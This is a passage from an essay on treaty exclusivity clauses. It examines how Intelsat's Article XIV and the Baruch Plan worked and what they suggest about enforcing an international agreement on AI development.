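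The ban on separate systems was weaker than it sounds. Schwartz (1986) recounts in *Pirates or Pioneers in Orbit?* that the Europeans had wanted the right to build their own systems whenever their national interest required. The negotiators resolved this with a preamble in favour of a single system, spoken assurances, and a five-year limit, after which the question would be reopened. The United States had a more practical hold over its partners because it controlled the rockets, as the dispute over launching Symphonie later showed.

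Geostationary satellites soon weakened the case for a single system. Planners had thought the network might need 20 to 50 satellites in low orbits, which only a worldwide partnership could pay for and coordinate. In 1965 Intelsat's first satellite, Early Bird, worked well in geostationary orbit, where three satellites are enough to cover the globe. A group of neighbouring countries could now consider buying its own satellites.

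When talks on a permanent Intelsat treaty opened in 1969, the United States asked members to agree that they "shall not establish, or join in the establishment of, or use" any other satellites for international public traffic. France led the opposition, with allies who shared its fears for national sovereignty over communications and its complaint that too few Intelsat contracts went to firms outside the United States. The American position looked less principled once the United States proposed separate satellites for its own domestic traffic.

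The compromise became Article XIV of the 1971 agreement, which took effect in February 1973. JAXA's *Article XIV*, a copy of the text published by the Japanese space agency, gives separate rules for each kind of service:

- For domestic traffic, a member consulted Intelsat's board only about radio interference and the use of orbits.
- For international public traffic, such as telephone calls, it also had to consult the Assembly of member states "to avoid significant economic harm" to Intelsat. The Assembly considered as well whether the new system would prejudice direct links between members.
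- For specialised services, such as weather satellites, the Assembly looked only at technical compatibility.
- Satellites "solely for national security purposes" were exempt.

The duty applied before a member acquired or used the satellites, and it covered companies as well as governments. The Assembly had six months to reply with recommendations, which Schwartz reports Intelsat and the United States agreed were not legally binding. A dispute could go to binding arbitration, and the Assembly could expel a member. Schwartz thought the Assembly was unlikely to expel the United States, because this would disrupt world communications and ruin Intelsat.

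### How Intelsat judged economic harm

The treaty did not define significant economic harm. In a 1985 order (excerpts published by JAXA), the US communications regulator, the FCC, noted that the negotiators had chosen "significant" as a compromise between "substantial" and "any". In practice Intelsat decided case by case, and mainly asked whether it would have carried the traffic itself.

By the mid-1980s members had put six separate international systems through the procedure, and Intelsat had cleared all of them, according to Schwartz. They included:

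- MARISAT, an American system for ships, in 1974
- ECS, a European regional network, in 1979
- Palapa-B, which served Indonesia and its neighbours, in 1979
- Arabsat, the network of the Arab League, in 1980

Intelsat accepted that land lines would otherwise have carried Arabsat's traffic and much of ECS's. It found that technical obstacles made its own service an unlikely alternative to an earlier Palapa satellite. It also cleared American and Canadian domestic satellites for some cross-border services, because routing those services through Intelsat would have made no economic sense for customers. ESA developed the ECS satellites, so European governments used one shared body to build a partial alternative to another, Intelsat.

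These decisions look reasonable one by one, but in each case Intelsat assessed only how much harm one separate system would do to it as it then was. A series of separate systems could each pass that test even if together they ended the single global system. Intelsat's Assembly recognised this in October 1985 and began to consider the cumulative effect as well. By then its largest member, the United States, had come to support separate systems.

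### How the United States came to license rivals

In March 1983 the company Orion asked the FCC for permission to run private satellites across the Atlantic. Four more companies, including PanAmSat, had applied by the end of May 1984. They wanted to sell or lease capacity for television, data and companies' internal networks, and most would let customers use small, cheap dishes. Intelsat charged every member the same price for the same kind of service, which helped poorer countries but suited large American customers less well.

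On 28 November 1984 President Reagan determined that separate systems were required in the national interest. The 1962 act that committed the United States to a global system had also reserved the right to create others. The FCC conditionally authorised the private systems on 25 July 1985.

The main condition on the rival satellite systems was that they could not connect to public telephone and telex networks, from which Intelsat earned most of its money. Under the FCC's own definition, Intelsat suffered significant harm only if its expected return on capital fell below what an investor could earn without risk. If safe bonds paid 8% and investments as risky as Intelsat paid 14%, a fall in Intelsat's return to 10% would count as harm, but not as significant harm.

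This standard was very lenient, because Intelsat set its charges to cover its costs and a return to its owners. If a rival took some of its traffic, Intelsat could raise its charges to restore the return, at least until more customers left. The United States had once asked other states to promise not to compete at all, but now its own regulator was deciding how much American competition Intelsat could withstand. The United States could end up judging its own companies in the same way under MacAskill's AI treaty, which uses the equally vague phrase "meaningfully automate".

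The American licences still had to go through Intelsat. *Coordination of a Separate Communications Satellite System Under the INTELSAT Agreements* (Hadar, 1991) describes the main cases. In 1987 Intelsat cleared PanAmSat's service between the United States and Peru, after estimating that Intelsat itself would lose at most 0.9% of its required revenue up to 1992. Other countries then joined the same system one after another.

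Astra, a television satellite for Luxembourg and Britain, was a harder case. Intelsat's staff estimated that it could cost the organisation 3.1% of its projected revenue, and more than a quarter of its income from television. An earlier internal study had suggested a rough guide, by which harm was probably not significant if one system took less than 5% of revenue and all separate systems together took no more than 10%. The systems that Intelsat had already cleared accounted for 3.6%, so the total with Astra was:

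3.6% + 3.1% = 6.7%

Astra met both limits, and Intelsat's director general recommended clearing it.

Orion was the procedure's most severe test. In 1989 Intelsat's board found that Orion's system, with capacity equal to 33 standard transponders (a satellite's relay channels), would cause significant economic harm. The American and British governments disagreed, but promised that Orion would stay off the public networks and would not exceed that capacity for international traffic. The board doubted that these promises would fully make up for the harm, and said it would develop business policies to cope with the competition. Orion completed the procedure all the same. In 1990 Intelsat even used the system its board had found harmful as the basis for a new rule, under which systems of up to 30 transponders that stayed off the public networks would normally be exempt from the economic test.

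Article XIV did have some effect. The ban on connecting private systems to the public networks was meant to keep the United States within its treaty obligations, and it kept those systems out of Intelsat's most valuable business for some years. But rivals kept growing, and by the mid-1990s, according to the OECD, the regional operator Eutelsat served 44 countries, 13 OECD members had domestic satellite systems, and PanAmSat and Orion were in business. Fibre-optic cables, which Article XIV did not cover, took much of the telephone traffic.

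In 2000 the US Congress passed a law calling for Intelsat's full privatisation, according to the GAO, the congressional watchdog. One of the law's conditions, listed in OpenJurist's *47 USC 763a*, was that technical coordination should no longer take place under Article XIV(d), which contains the harm test. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

Forethought nonetheless counts early Intelsat as a success, because it reached global coverage in 1969 and kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. MacAskill wants only a short monopoly on AGI, so that might be long enough. But for much of that time few members could have built a competing system, so their compliance is weak evidence of how a state with a leading AI company would behave.

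### The Baruch Plan

The earliest and strictest proposal was a March 1946 report on controlling atomic energy by an American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. It argued that inspection alone would fail, because the same mines and plants could supply power stations or bombs, and inspectors would have to guess what a government intended. If only an international authority were allowed to do dangerous work, any national enrichment plant would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. Supporters of a single AI developer could use the same argument, since inspectors who found a large training run elsewhere would not have to judge its purpose.

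Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States, presented a tougher version to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. The new authority would have "managerial control or ownership" of all atomic activities that could threaten world security, starting with uranium mines, and states would not be allowed to run dangerous plants of their own. The authority would license and inspect other atomic activities, such as small research reactors.

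The authority's inspectors would look for violations. Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for offences such as building a bomb or running a dangerous project without a licence. He left the penalties to be set in the treaty, but insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto them, which could have meant war if the offender was a great power.

The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the control system was working. Until then, the Soviet Union would have to open its territory and hand over its uranium while its rival kept the only atomic weapons. That would have put the Soviet Union in the worst position in the payoff table used earlier for AI, holding back while the other side was ahead. On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing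 ones within three months, then work out controls later. The United States would then have given up its bombs with no way to check whether the Soviet Union was building any. Neither side would go first. The United States held a nuclear test at Bikini Atoll on 1 July, while the talks were going on.

The Soviet government also expected to lose votes in an authority where most members would be friendly to Washington, so giving up the veto was a much greater sacrifice for Moscow. Foreign ownership of mines and factories was hard to reconcile with the Soviet planned economy and secrecy. On 30 December 1946 the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. By 1948 the talks were deadlocked.

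The plan might have failed even if it had been less strict. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and the first Soviet reactor started up five days before the vote. He might well have refused any agreement that stopped this work while the United States knew how to make bombs and the Soviet Union did not. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and Britain followed in October 1952.

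### The four cases beside ESA

The table gives the main duty that bears on members' own programmes. For the Baruch Plan, it gives what the plan proposed.

| Body | Duty | Who judges | Penalty | Parallel programmes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | None on members; CERN itself avoids duplication | International Court of Justice, for treaty disputes | Loss of membership, but no duty to break | Grew, then shrank as costs rose |
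| ESA | Give notice of civil projects and offer others a share | ESA Council, then arbitrators | Binding award or loss of membership | Continued, though Germany's civil programme has shrunk |
| Euratom | Report research and investment plans if asked or required; buy fuel through the agency | Commission and Court of Justice | Loss of materials for companies; a ruling without a fine for states | Grew, including the French bomb |
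| Intelsat, from 1973 | Consult first and avoid significant economic harm | Assembly, then arbitrators | Non-binding findings; binding award or expulsion in a dispute | Grew, first regional and then private |
| Baruch Plan | No dangerous atomic work by states | International authority and Security Council | Punishment without a veto | Grew after the talks failed |

Neither Euratom nor Intelsat applied its main restrictions to military work, and ESA members have to offer each other a share only in civil projects. CERN does no military work, so it needs no such exemption. Only the Baruch Plan tried to control what armed forces most wanted. An AI treaty meant for restraint would have to do the same, since an exemption for defence would cover some of the most dangerous uses.

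### How much these cases can show

Parallel programmes grew in all five cases, at least for a time. This is weak evidence that exclusivity clauses do not work, because four of the bodies never had a lasting exclusivity clause and the fifth was never created.

States also chose clauses they expected to find acceptable. France wanted a bomb, so it insisted on a Euratom that allowed one, and it wanted European communications satellites, so it opposed the American ban. Its later programmes followed from those aims at least as much as from the wording of the treaties. CERN, ESA, Euratom's civil side and Intelsat also had little reason to demand restraint, because a second accelerator does not harm the first, and a second satellite network cost Intelsat money but endangered nobody. Governments that feared each other's AI programmes might accept terms that nobody thought worthwhile for communications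 satellites.

A fairer test would compare the same states under a strict clause and a loose one. Intelsat comes closest because it replaced a ban with a consultation rule while keeping many of the same members. Separate systems multiplied afterwards, but in the same years satellites became cheaper, the Europeans built Ariane and no longer depended on American rockets, and governments turned against telephone monopolies. The looser rule may have been more a result of these changes than a cause of the growth in separate systems.

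In arms control, a much stricter promise has mostly held. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, more than 180 states have agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let international inspectors check their civil nuclear plants. Germany and Italy are among them, and South Africa dismantled its bombs before it joined. But the treaty let the five states that had already tested a weapon keep theirs. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Most of the states that accepted the ban had no weapons to give up, whereas restraint in AI would depend mainly on the United States and China.
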